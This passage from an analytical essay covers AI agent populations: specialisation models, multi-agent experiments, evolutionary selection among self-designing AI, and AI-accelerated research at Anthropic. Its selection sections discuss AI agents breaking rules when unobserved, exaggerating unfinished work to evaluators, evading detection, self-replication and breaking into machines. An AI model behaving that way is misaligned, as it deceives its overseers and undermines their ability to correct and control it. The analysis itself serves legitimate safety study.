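Specialisation could strengthen the effect of population size on research, since researchers can specialise more in a larger population. One of Kremer's calculations implies that doubling the population raises research output per person by about 15 per cent. This gives only a rough idea of the possible gains, because the calculation uses round figures for modern growth and cannot separate specialisation from other benefits of size, such as closer contact between researchers.

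### The cost of coordination

Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that this usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. Smith's example was a pin factory whose workers each performed one step. If market size had been the only limit on specialisation, England's several pin factories should have merged and divided the work further. Presumably they didn't because merging would have cost more than it gained.

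In their model, n identical workers form a team and each takes an equal share of the tasks. With some of the letters changed, the net output of each member is

y = A × H^γ × n^s − λ × n^q.

The first term is the benefit of specialisation, which increases with team size n, general knowledge H and technology A. The second is the cost of coordination, including shirking, misunderstandings and members who hold out for a larger share. Because q is greater than s, the costs eventually rise faster than the benefits. The best team size is the one at which an additional specialist adds exactly as much benefit as cost:

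n* = (sAH^γ/(qλ))^(1/(q−s)).

The best team size increases with H, so a team with more knowledge can profitably divide its work more finely. The finer division makes additional knowledge more useful. At the best team size, output is proportional to H raised to the power γq/(q − s). If people invest part of their output in new knowledge, growth eventually stops when this exponent is below 1, settles at a steady rate when it equals 1, and accelerates when it is above 1.

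For example, if γ is 0.8 and q is 1, the power without specialisation is 0.8, so returns to knowledge diminish and growth stops. With s = 0.1 the power is 0.89, which is still too low to sustain growth. With s = 0.2 it is 1, and with s = 0.3 it is 1.14. Division of labour can therefore make a process accelerate that would otherwise have died out. Cooperative improvement and accumulated knowledge are also hard to separate in practice, because each raises the return on the other.

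AI agents may have lower coordination costs than people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so an organisation would need fewer layers of management, and that copies of one agent could share a goal. In Becker and Murphy's model, lower coordination costs mean a lower λ, which makes the best team larger and growth faster. But λ does not appear in the power γq/(q − s), so lowering it does not determine whether growth accelerates. That depends on how quickly coordination costs rise with team size.

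### An illustration of growth that runs away and growth that stops

The size of these effects is easier to see in an equation made up for illustration, which comes from none of these economists. Let N be the number of agents. Each produces a surplus above its own running cost, and the group spends the whole surplus on more agents. Because larger groups are more specialised, the surplus per agent is proportional to N^β. Then

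dN/dt = gN^(1+β).

In the notation of the general growth equation, φ is 1 + β. Start with 100 agents, and let β be 0.1 and g be 0.05 a week. Doubling the group then raises the surplus per agent by 7 per cent, about half of the effect in Kremer's calculation. The group initially grows by 7.9 per cent a week and doubles in about 8.5 weeks. Each later doubling takes only 93 per cent as long as the one before, so growth is hyperbolic and N becomes infinite after

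1/(βg × 100^β) ≈ 126 weeks.

The table compares this group with two others that start with the same size and growth rate. In one, the surplus per agent doesn't depend on size (β = 0), and in the other, it falls as the group grows.

| Week | β = 0.1 | β = 0 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 910 | 725 | 396 |
| 50 | 15,500 | 5,260 | 889 |
| 75 | 830,000 | 38,100 | 1,580 |
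| 100 | 670 million | 276,000 | 2,460 |
| 126 | infinite | 2.2 million | 3,600 |

For the first few months, the groups with β = 0.1 and β = 0 would be hard to tell apart by size alone.

Now give each agent a coordination cost of 0.00005N a week, and suppose there is only enough computing power for K = 1,000 agents. As the supply runs out, each unit of surplus buys less, which the bracket from the logistic equation can represent:

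dN/dt = gN^(1+β) × (1 − N/K) − 0.00005N².

The next table shows weekly growth rates for groups of different sizes, with β = 0.1.

| Agents | No limits | Coordination cost only | Coordination cost and fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| 167 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| 500 | 9.3% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| 657 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 2,154 | 10.8% | 0% | impossible |

The group stops growing at 657 agents when both limits apply, although there is room for 1,000. It stops at 2,154 when only the coordination cost applies.

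A group can avoid the coordination limit by splitting up. Growth per agent is fastest in a team of 167, at 7.5 per cent a week. If the agents form separate teams of that size, and each team divides when it grows too large, the population doubles about every nine weeks for as long as it can buy computing power. The need to coordinate therefore rules out the infinite growth at week 126 but still allows exponential growth. If the supply of computing power is fixed, the population would stop growing at about 900 agents, even in separate teams of 167.

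The illustration assumes that an agent always needs the same amount of computing power. If agents found ways to use less, they would raise K, much as inventions let the population in Kremer's model keep growing on a fixed amount of land.

### Do AI agents gain from dividing their work?

Estimates of β for present AI agents depend on what the agents do. If each agent handles separate customers, twice as many agents do twice as much work, and β is 0. If many copies attack the same problem, they often duplicate each other's work. Ord's estimate that 16 agents needed about four times as many tokens as one corresponds to a β of about −0.5. β is positive only if agents become more productive by working with others, which specialisation is supposed to achieve.

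Genewein and colleagues doubt that this happens much at present. In most groups, the specialists are one general-purpose model with different prompts, or generalists that divide the roles among themselves, so the gains often come from working in parallel. The researchers consider it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve the synergies that people get from their differences. The foragers in the Allelopathy experiment gained from specialising when they had separate neural networks, which copies of one model with different prompts do not have.

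*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports the largest experiments on how such groups organise themselves. Groups of 4 to 256 agents worked on more than 20,000 artificial business tasks, ranging from a simple security review to disputes in which a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief wanted incompatible things. Another language model scored each answer from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

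Groups of 64 agents scored 0.964 on average and groups of 256 scored 0.967, a difference that chance could easily explain. The larger groups had four times as many agents but cost 4.6 times as much, so cost grew slightly faster than group size, although Dochkina calls the scaling sub-linear. In the groups of 256, about 45 per cent of the agents chose to do nothing.

The scaling test to 256 agents could hardly have detected gains from size, so it is weak evidence against them. It used only the easiest kind of task, on which groups of 64 already scored close to the maximum. It left out the hardest tasks, on which groups of 32 or 64 agents scored only 0.61 and had plenty of room to improve. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is far behind current ones. The smallest groups had four agents, so the results also don't show what a group adds to a single agent.

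The agents named their own roles. Groups of 8 came up with 5,006 different names over the course of the experiments, and groups of 64 came up with 5,010. If larger groups had divided the work more finely, as Smith and Young would have expected, the second number should have been much higher. The agents also invented new roles for each task instead of keeping old ones, so none of them built up experience in a speciality. Dochkina sees this flexibility as an advantage, because a language model can change roles freely. That may be right, but Yang and Borland's loop depends on practice at one job making further specialisation worthwhile, and this flexibility removes that step.

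In another set of experiments, agents had skill profiles that changed over time, and the system assigned work based on those profiles. Dochkina reports that an index of role stability rose from 0.75 with 4 agents to 0.91 with 64. This would suggest that larger groups specialise more when skills can accumulate. But elsewhere the paper gives the same two figures as the share of roles that were unique, so it is unclear what they measure.

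Dividing up a single task did help when the agents could see what the others had finished. Sixteen agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took turns, and each read all the earlier contributions before choosing a role or dropping out. They scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 when one agent assigned all the roles in advance. In a pilot with eight agents on the smaller model, taking turns scored 0.724. Agents that chose their roles at the same moment, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks, scored 0.503 because they often duplicated each other's work. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments had the same difficulty when they all went to the same server. Taking turns solves this problem, but a task takes longer as the number of agents grows.

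More capable models may be better at dividing work without help. Groups of eight agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when they could organise themselves than when they had fixed roles (0.594 against 0.574), while groups running the weaker GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). This would fit Becker and Murphy's argument that knowledge makes a finer division of labour worthwhile, though the differences are small and a single automated judge gave all the scores.

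The clearest saving came from using different models. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 95 per cent of Claude's score on fairly complex tasks at about one twenty-fourth of the price, and Dochkina recommends keeping expensive models for difficult work. If a firm's tasks all cost the same on Claude and it moved 80 per cent of them to DeepSeek, its bill would fall by 77 per cent, and the same budget would pay for 4.3 times as much work. This division of labour frees resources, which is the first step in the cooperative loop. But none of the groups could spend what they saved on more agents, so the experiments do not test whether one saving leads to another.

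### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use history to make a more optimistic case for groups in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and human language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the whole system's role in the economy. They expect AI to continue this sequence through societies of people and agents.

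The examples are better evidence that groups matter than that specialisation produces compounding growth. The link between primate intelligence and group size comes from the social brain hypothesis, that species in larger groups evolved larger brains. If so, individual hardware did improve. Language and writing mainly preserve and spread knowledge, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a separate mechanism. The scribe is a real example of division of labour, but the essay does not estimate how fast such systems grew or whether each improvement sped up the next.

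In earlier work, Evans and colleagues also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason through something like a debate, questioning and correcting their ideas from different points of view. Encouraging this made their answers more accurate. Models also did it more when training rewarded them only for correct answers, so useful social reasoning can appear even when training doesn't target it. However, the whole debate takes place inside one model. If a single system can get the benefits of several viewpoints without having to coordinate several agents, the case for large groups is weaker.

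They also describe agents that copy themselves when a problem is too complex, give each copy a different part, and combine the results. The group shrinks again afterwards. This could keep the team close to the best size in Becker and Murphy's model for each problem. But copies that disappear after each problem can't become better specialists unless they leave notes or tools that later copies can use. Improvement would then depend mainly on accumulated knowledge.

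An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving two groups the same model and computing power and a long series of varied tasks. In one group, agents would keep their specialities and notes from task to task. In the other, every agent would be a generalist with access to all the notes. Both groups could use any computing power they saved to run more agents. If the specialists kept saving as much from round to round while the generalists saved less and less, division of labour would be contributing something that shared knowledge could not.

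## Selection among AI systems that design their successors

Firms can add AI agents by copying them, which leaves the design unchanged, but AI systems also help design their successors. People decide which of the new designs get computing power, so some designs leave many descendants and others leave none. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and militaries could cause this selection to shape AI more than its designers' intentions do.

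Hendrycks started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI development meets all three because AI systems differ, developers base new systems on old ones, and users adopt some systems far more than others. A company that checks every decision its agents make falls behind one that doesn't, and an agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has more ways to get results than one that never will. Hendrycks expected the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules, even if no developer wanted them to be.

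### Breeding or wild selection?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. In their view, selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody with foresight directs it. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. AI is still domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

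They write that domestication "may provide a better analogue" for the evolution of AI, and that nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will breed selfish systems. They do not equate domesticated with safe. An army that selected its AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely, much as breeders did with fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

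Boudry and Friederich use aviation as an example of market competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records, and regulators enforce standards. Competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because AI has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand much less about how it works.

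Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios such as Tierra, selection arises by itself. But they doubt that breeding would keep AI under control. Farmers select cows for milk, which does not help cows escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for ways around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

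In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. Boudry argues that a drive to dominate must come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But an ordinary chess program can only choose moves. The example shows that skill at a narrow task does not bring a wish to escape, but it is little evidence about an agent that can rent servers and write code.

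Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens when many people copy and modify freely available models. They think it looks more like ecology than farming, while Boudry compares it to the way thousands of farmers bred medieval crops with no common plan. Both descriptions could be right. Boudry and Friederich concede that market competition can lead to results that none of the competitors intended. Capability could rise in this way without anyone aiming for it, even if each buyer chose carefully.

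In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) discuss how near the ecosystem scenario is. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. For copying to become evolution, the copies must also have heritable differences that affect which of them spread. Boudry expects some systems to go feral eventually, but thinks the result will resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable.

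Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems able to plan their own redesign would direct their evolution with foresight, so selection would be at least as directed as it is under human control. The systems would then be aiming to improve. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, instead asks how selection would affect programs that design their successors, whatever those programs aim for.

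### A model of programs that propose successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes a population in which each program proposes a successor. The chance that program m proposes program n is Q_nm. People have no control over this chance, because it follows mechanically from the program's code. They do control the program's fitness f_m, which is the computing power they allot to its descendants. If y_m is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of program n in the next is

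Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m.

For example, if a program has fitness 2 and proposes design A three-quarters of the time and design B the rest, each unit of the program leaves 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B. Only relative fitness affects the programs' shares of the population, so the model applies even if the supply of processors is fixed.

To see whether fitness must rise, Harris uses an equation that George Price published in 1972. Let z be any measurable trait, x_n the share of program n, and bars averages over the population. Then

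change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ_n (f_n x_n/f̄)(z′_n − z_n),

where z′_n is the average value of the trait among the successors of program n. The first term is selection. It is positive if programs with more of the trait get more computing power. The second term measures how successors differ from their parents, with more weight on the parents that get more computing power.

Now let the trait be fitness itself, and suppose every program simply copies itself. The second term disappears, which leaves

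change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄.

This is a version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can never fall. If half of the programs have fitness 3 and half have fitness 1, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. Average fitness therefore rises by 0.5, to 2.5, as the fitter programs grow to three-quarters of the population. In the next generation it rises by 0.3. The gains shrink as the less fit programs disappear, and the average can never exceed 3, so this improvement is not recursive.

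Even that guarantee fails when programs design their successors instead of copying themselves. Suppose the fitness-3 programs design successors whose fitness averages 2, while the others still copy themselves. Selection adds 0.5 to the average as before, but the second term subtracts 0.75, so average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75. In biology the second term is usually small, because mutations are small and rare. An AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it, so the second term can be large, whether positive or negative. Redesign could therefore raise fitness much faster than selection among existing programs, or cancel all the gains from selection.

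Frequent mutation can also defeat the fittest organisms in biology. Picture fitness as the height of a hill over a plane of possible genotypes, where offspring land at random distances from their parents. Harris shows that a population around a bell-shaped hill of height f_max grows in the long run by a factor of

f_max × 2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

per generation, where ν is the variance of mutations divided by the squared width of the hill. On a narrow hill with height 2 and ν = 1, the factor is only 0.76, because most offspring land on the slopes or beyond. On a broad hill with height 1.2 and ν = 0.01, it is 1.09. The lower hill therefore wins, an effect known as "survival of the flattest", which experiments with viruses have confirmed. Harris's programs, however, never settle around a hill in this way. The number of possible one-terabyte programs has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris treats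 evolution as a one-way walk along an endlessly branching tree.

### How to measure the success of a line

If a program's own fitness does not determine its long-run success, something about its descendants must. Harris defines the lineage exponent as the long-run factor by which a line grows per generation. If one unit of program n leaves Z_n(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is

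g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.

Suppose two lines of AI systems start with equal shares of the population, and one grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and the other by 1.1. The ratio of the faster line to the slower one then grows by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each generation. The faster line holds 70.5 per cent of the population after 10 generations and 98.7 per cent after 50. A modest but lasting difference in growth can therefore let one line take over almost completely, even if the other never gets worse.

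The exponent is a geometric mean over generations, so a line with steady fitness can outgrow one with a higher arithmetic mean. For example, a line whose average fitness alternates between 1.5 and 0.8 has an arithmetic mean of 1.15, but it grows by a factor of 1.2 every two generations, or about 1.095 per generation. A line that stays at 1.1 eventually overtakes it. Some lines fluctuate in ever longer cycles, so their growth factor never settles. Harris handles these by tracking the highest and lowest values to which the factor keeps returning.

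A line can also win after a bad start. If one design always has fitness 1.1, and a rival needs ten generations at 0.9 before its descendants reach 1.2, the rival's share falls from half to about 12 per cent by generation 10. It draws level around generation 33 and reaches 91 per cent by generation 60. In practice, this depends on how long whoever allots the computing power would keep running a line that is behind. In Harris's equations, a line can shrink to any fraction and still recover, but a company with a limited number of machines might simply delete it.

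No descendant can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes everything its descendants will achieve. Programs can still improve, but a line can only keep its potential or lose it. In one of Harris's examples, a program with fitness 1 is equally likely to propose a successor with fitness 1.5 or 0.5. The next step changes fitness by 0.25, the one after by 0.125, and so on. The line that always improves approaches a fitness of 2. A line that gets worse at the first step can never get above 1, and its share of the population shrinks toward zero. Fitness rises in this population, but each gain is half as large as the last.

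### When fitness falls for ever

The simplest case in which selection fails is a single line of programs, each of which proposes exactly one successor with half its own fitness. Fitness falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and approaches zero. People can't favor a better design when they allot computing power, because there is never a second design to give it to. The selection term in the Price equation is zero because a population with one member has no variation. All the change comes from the redesigns.

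A capable AI system might design a worse successor. Harris agrees that this seems odd, but notes that a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards later success. A program could also misjudge its own design. In either case, the obvious precaution is to keep the old version, and Harris analyses two ways of doing so.

The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a probability η of proposing a successor no less fit than itself, for example by sometimes proposing a copy of itself. If a program has fitness f, its descendants in lines where fitness never falls multiply by at least ηf in each generation. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is therefore at least ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness that the population can reach or approach arbitrarily closely.

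This guarantee is weak. With η = 0.1 and f* = 1.5, the floor is 0.15, which may be far below where the population started. Average fitness need not converge either. Harris constructs an example in which the main line has a constant fitness of 1, but some successors always branch off into worse designs that alternate between useless and mediocre. If half of all successors preserve their parent's fitness and the mediocre designs have a fitness of 0.5, the average eventually alternates between 0.40 and 0.625 from one generation to the next, forever. A program with fitness 1 is always present, but it and its copies keep producing failures.

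The stronger condition, η-locking, prevents this. It requires every program to propose a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. The table applies η-locking, with η = 0.1, to the single line whose fitness halves at each step.

| Generation | Average fitness, no locked copies | Average fitness, 10% locked | Share held by locked copies of the first program |
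|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.86 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.96 | 93% |

Harris proves that under η-locking, average fitness approaches f* if f* is finite. For example, suppose η is 0.1 and f* is 1.2. At least a tenth of the successors of programs that are still redesigning themselves become locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Locked copies have no such loss, so those with a fitness above 1.08 multiply faster. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.08 and 1.2, so eventually nearly the whole population consists of locked copies with a fitness close to 1.2.

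"Maximum" here means the best that these programs would ever propose, which in the table is the fitness of the first program. Locking keeps a good design but doesn't help find a better one. The archive in the Red Queen Gödel Machine similarly keeps old code versions available, although an archived version can still become the parent of a new one.

If fitness has no upper limit, the result no longer holds. Suppose 10 per cent of each new program's successors are locked copies, 10 per cent are a vastly better design, and the other 80 per cent are useless. If each new design is good enough for its successors to far outnumber all earlier locked copies, about 80 per cent of the population is useless in every generation, even as average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that with locking and unlimited fitness, the average must reach arbitrarily high values at some times, but does not know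 whether it can keep falling back to low values in between.

### When deceiving the evaluators pays

So far, fitness has meant only the computing power that people allot. They may allot it for the wrong reasons. In a further version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts:

f = f_C + f_D.

The first part of fitness comes from real capability and the second from misleading the people who evaluate the program. Harris assumes that the two are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing a capable successor. With η-locking and a finite maximum, both parts approach their highest reachable values, because total fitness approaches the largest possible sum, and a sum of two independent parts is largest only when each part is.

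Suppose that capable, honest programs have a fitness of 1, and that equally capable programs which overstate their results have a fitness of 1.2. If the exaggerators start as 1 per cent of the population and all programs copy themselves accurately, they make up half of it after about 25 generations and 99 per cent after about 50. A habit of describing unfinished work as finished would be enough to make a program an exaggerator, even without any intention to deceive.

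Harris's result bears on an objection that Boudry and Friederich raised against Hendrycks. A selfish AI might pass its tests by hiding its motives, but they replied that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to produce the deception, it would have to build up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against it, and they knew of no compelling reason to expect that. Harris's result gives a reason for the build-up, since evaluators who are easy to fool reward deception without noticing. It doesn't give a reason why developers would fail to select against deception, because the model's rule for allotting computing power never changes, which leaves developers no way to respond.

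In practice developers do react. Boudry observes that AI laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, and takes this as evidence that deception lowers fitness. Whether it does depends on how often they catch it. Suppose an exaggerating program gains the same 20 per cent when it is not caught, and its developers delete it when it is. If they catch it with probability p in each generation, its line grows by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for an honest line. Exaggeration therefore dies out if they catch more than one case in six. But a variant that is harder to catch can still spread. If the detection rate is 10 per cent instead of 30, for example, the growth factor is 1.08 instead of 0.84. The developers' checks would then select for exaggeration that gets past them, as Müller and colleagues warn.

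Harris proposes that people allot computing power according to performance on a well-defined computational task rather than human judgement, so that programs gain no advantage by charming an evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, already works roughly this way. According to Boudry, the agents' scores on two sets of programming problems largely determine which of them reproduce. Harris notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the task itself. Such tests would remove only the pressure to deceive people. Many valuable kinds of work also have no objective score, and somebody has to judge whether the chosen task is a good substitute.

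Automatic tests can also miss rare and catastrophic failures because, as Müller and colleagues point out, evaluators can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour. A program that fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without failing. Harris's results give little assurance against such failures. If usefulness stays within limits and varies smoothly with fitness, the population's average usefulness approaches its value at maximum fitness. But if one bad program can cause unlimited harm, expected usefulness can be catastrophically low even when nearly all programs are excellent.

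### Could this selection be recursive?

No program in Harris's model needs a goal. Harris considers it unhelpful to talk about intentions here, because a program's proposals follow from its code and the machine it runs on. A program instructed only to write the next version would fit the model, whether or not it tried to make that version better. However, the model assumes that programs design successors, so it cannot explain why agents that compete for processor time while booking flights would start designing successors. Somebody has to give them that task, or they have to adopt it as a means to something else.

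Given that assumption, selection can favour better designers even when nobody rewards good design. Suppose two lines start with equal shares and a fitness of 1, and people allot computing power only for ordinary work. Programs in one line propose successors as fit as themselves, while those in the other propose successors 1 per cent fitter than themselves. The better designers make up 61 per cent of the population after 10 generations and all but about five millionths of it after 50. This resembles the Avida experiments in which programs evolved a supply of useful mutations, but it doesn't require a changing environment.

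Improvement compounds only if better designers also produce successors that are better at designing. Harris does not specify the chances Q_nm, so this is possible in the model, but the model provides no reason to expect it. Comparisons like the MetaRSI-v1 test are needed to find out whether it happens in real systems.

The theorem about rising fitness gives only limited support for recursive improvement. It requires fitness to have a finite maximum, so the gains must eventually shrink. Fitness rises as the population fills with locked copies, which have stopped designing anything new, while the programs that still experiment dwindle to a negligible share. Gains could keep growing only if fitness had no limit, and in that case there is no guarantee that most programs are any good.

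Fitness can reach a limit before capability does, though. If people allot computing power by test score, fitness stops rising when programs score 100 per cent. Capability could still rise after that, but selection would no longer favour it. A company could use such a cap to prevent unintended improvement, by allotting no extra computing power for performance above a fixed standard.

The model also gives all programs the same fixed period to produce a successor, so lines compete on growth per generation. In a real market, a fast designer would have an advantage. A line that grows by a factor of 1.1 every month grows by a factor of 1.33 in three months, and would overtake one that grows by a factor of 1.2 every three months. Competition might therefore favour small, quick redesigns over large ones that take longer to test.

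The results also depend on who allocates the computing power. Harris notes that the mathematics is the same however fitness is determined. But if AI systems could earn or steal processor time for themselves, selection would favour skill at getting it, whether or not people found the programs useful. This is the feral case, on which Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich agree.

Finally, Harris's programs cannot communicate, trade, form alliances or combine their code, and they do not adjust their designs to what their rivals are doing. Boudry and Friederich stress that this is unlike real technology. Companies constantly borrow from competitors and build on openly published models, so lines of descent mix and selection between separate lines weakens. In the example with growth factors of 1.2 and 1.1, the slower line is doomed only because it can never learn from the faster one. If it could copy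 or buy the better design, both might survive, and each could build on the other's advances, like the two laboratories in Burtsev's model.

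## AI companies competing for customers and computing power

Harris's model takes as given the supply of computing power and the rule for allocating it. In the AI industry, firms have to earn or raise the money for computing power, and those with better models can usually earn and raise more. This makes the industry the largest real case of AI improving under competition for a scarce resource. Unlike in most of the simulations, successful firms can also pay to increase the total supply.

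### How sales pay for better models

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a commercial flywheel in which companies use more revenue to buy more computing power, which keeps revenue growing. People make a decision at every step.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers pay for a model, for example to write software | Customers, who can choose a rival's model |
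| 2 | The firm spends revenue and investors' money on computing power | Executives, investors and suppliers of chips and electricity |
| 3 | The firm divides its computing power between customers, experiments and training | Executives |
| 4 | Researchers and AI agents look for better ways to train models | Researchers, who choose problems and judge results |
| 5 | The firm trains and tests a new model | Executives, who decide when to train it and whether to release it |
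| 6 | The new model attracts customers and helps with research | Customers and the firm's own staff |

Coding models connect two feedback loops. Firms build them to sell to software developers, but AI research also involves a lot of programming, so the same product brings in money and speeds up step 4. The commercial loop runs through all six steps and can take years if someone has to build a data centre first. The research loop goes from step 6 straight back to step 4, so it takes only as long as the firm needs to find an improvement, train a model with it and start using that model.

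AI companies' spending on computing and their revenue are both growing quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

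Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. This is a simpler explanation for the rising growth rate than a loop that is gaining strength. Suppose one firm earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither firm's growth rate has risen. This acceleration is selection of the kind that Fisher's theorem describes, and it ends when the faster firm makes up nearly the whole market.

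Revenue is also a poor measure of capability, since a firm can win customers by cutting prices. Finding out whether better models lead to faster improvement requires looking at the research itself.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

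Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

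The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that unreleased internal models make this interpretation hard to defend.

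METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI would be adding about 0.7 of the old pace, or about 0.3 if the lower estimate of 1.4 times is right. Either way, better models have made further improvement faster, so the process is recursive. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. But other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

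Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The redactions show how competition can weaken a loop, because secrecy reduces the sharing that can make Burtsev's linked laboratories self-amplifying.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

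If overall progress has doubled, the research that produces it must have changed by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, called training compute, and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose that better algorithms supplied 60 per cent of earlier growth in capability and that training compute keeps growing at the same rate as before. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

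Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same experimental computing power then requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is weak evidence, since people judge their own productivity badly and Cotra considers the tenfold estimate very uncertain.

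Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Researchers who have more ideas and write code faster can make use of more experiments, so a firm has good reason to buy computing power for them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If labour and computing power both grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra computing power alone 1.9 times. After allowing for growth in research computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

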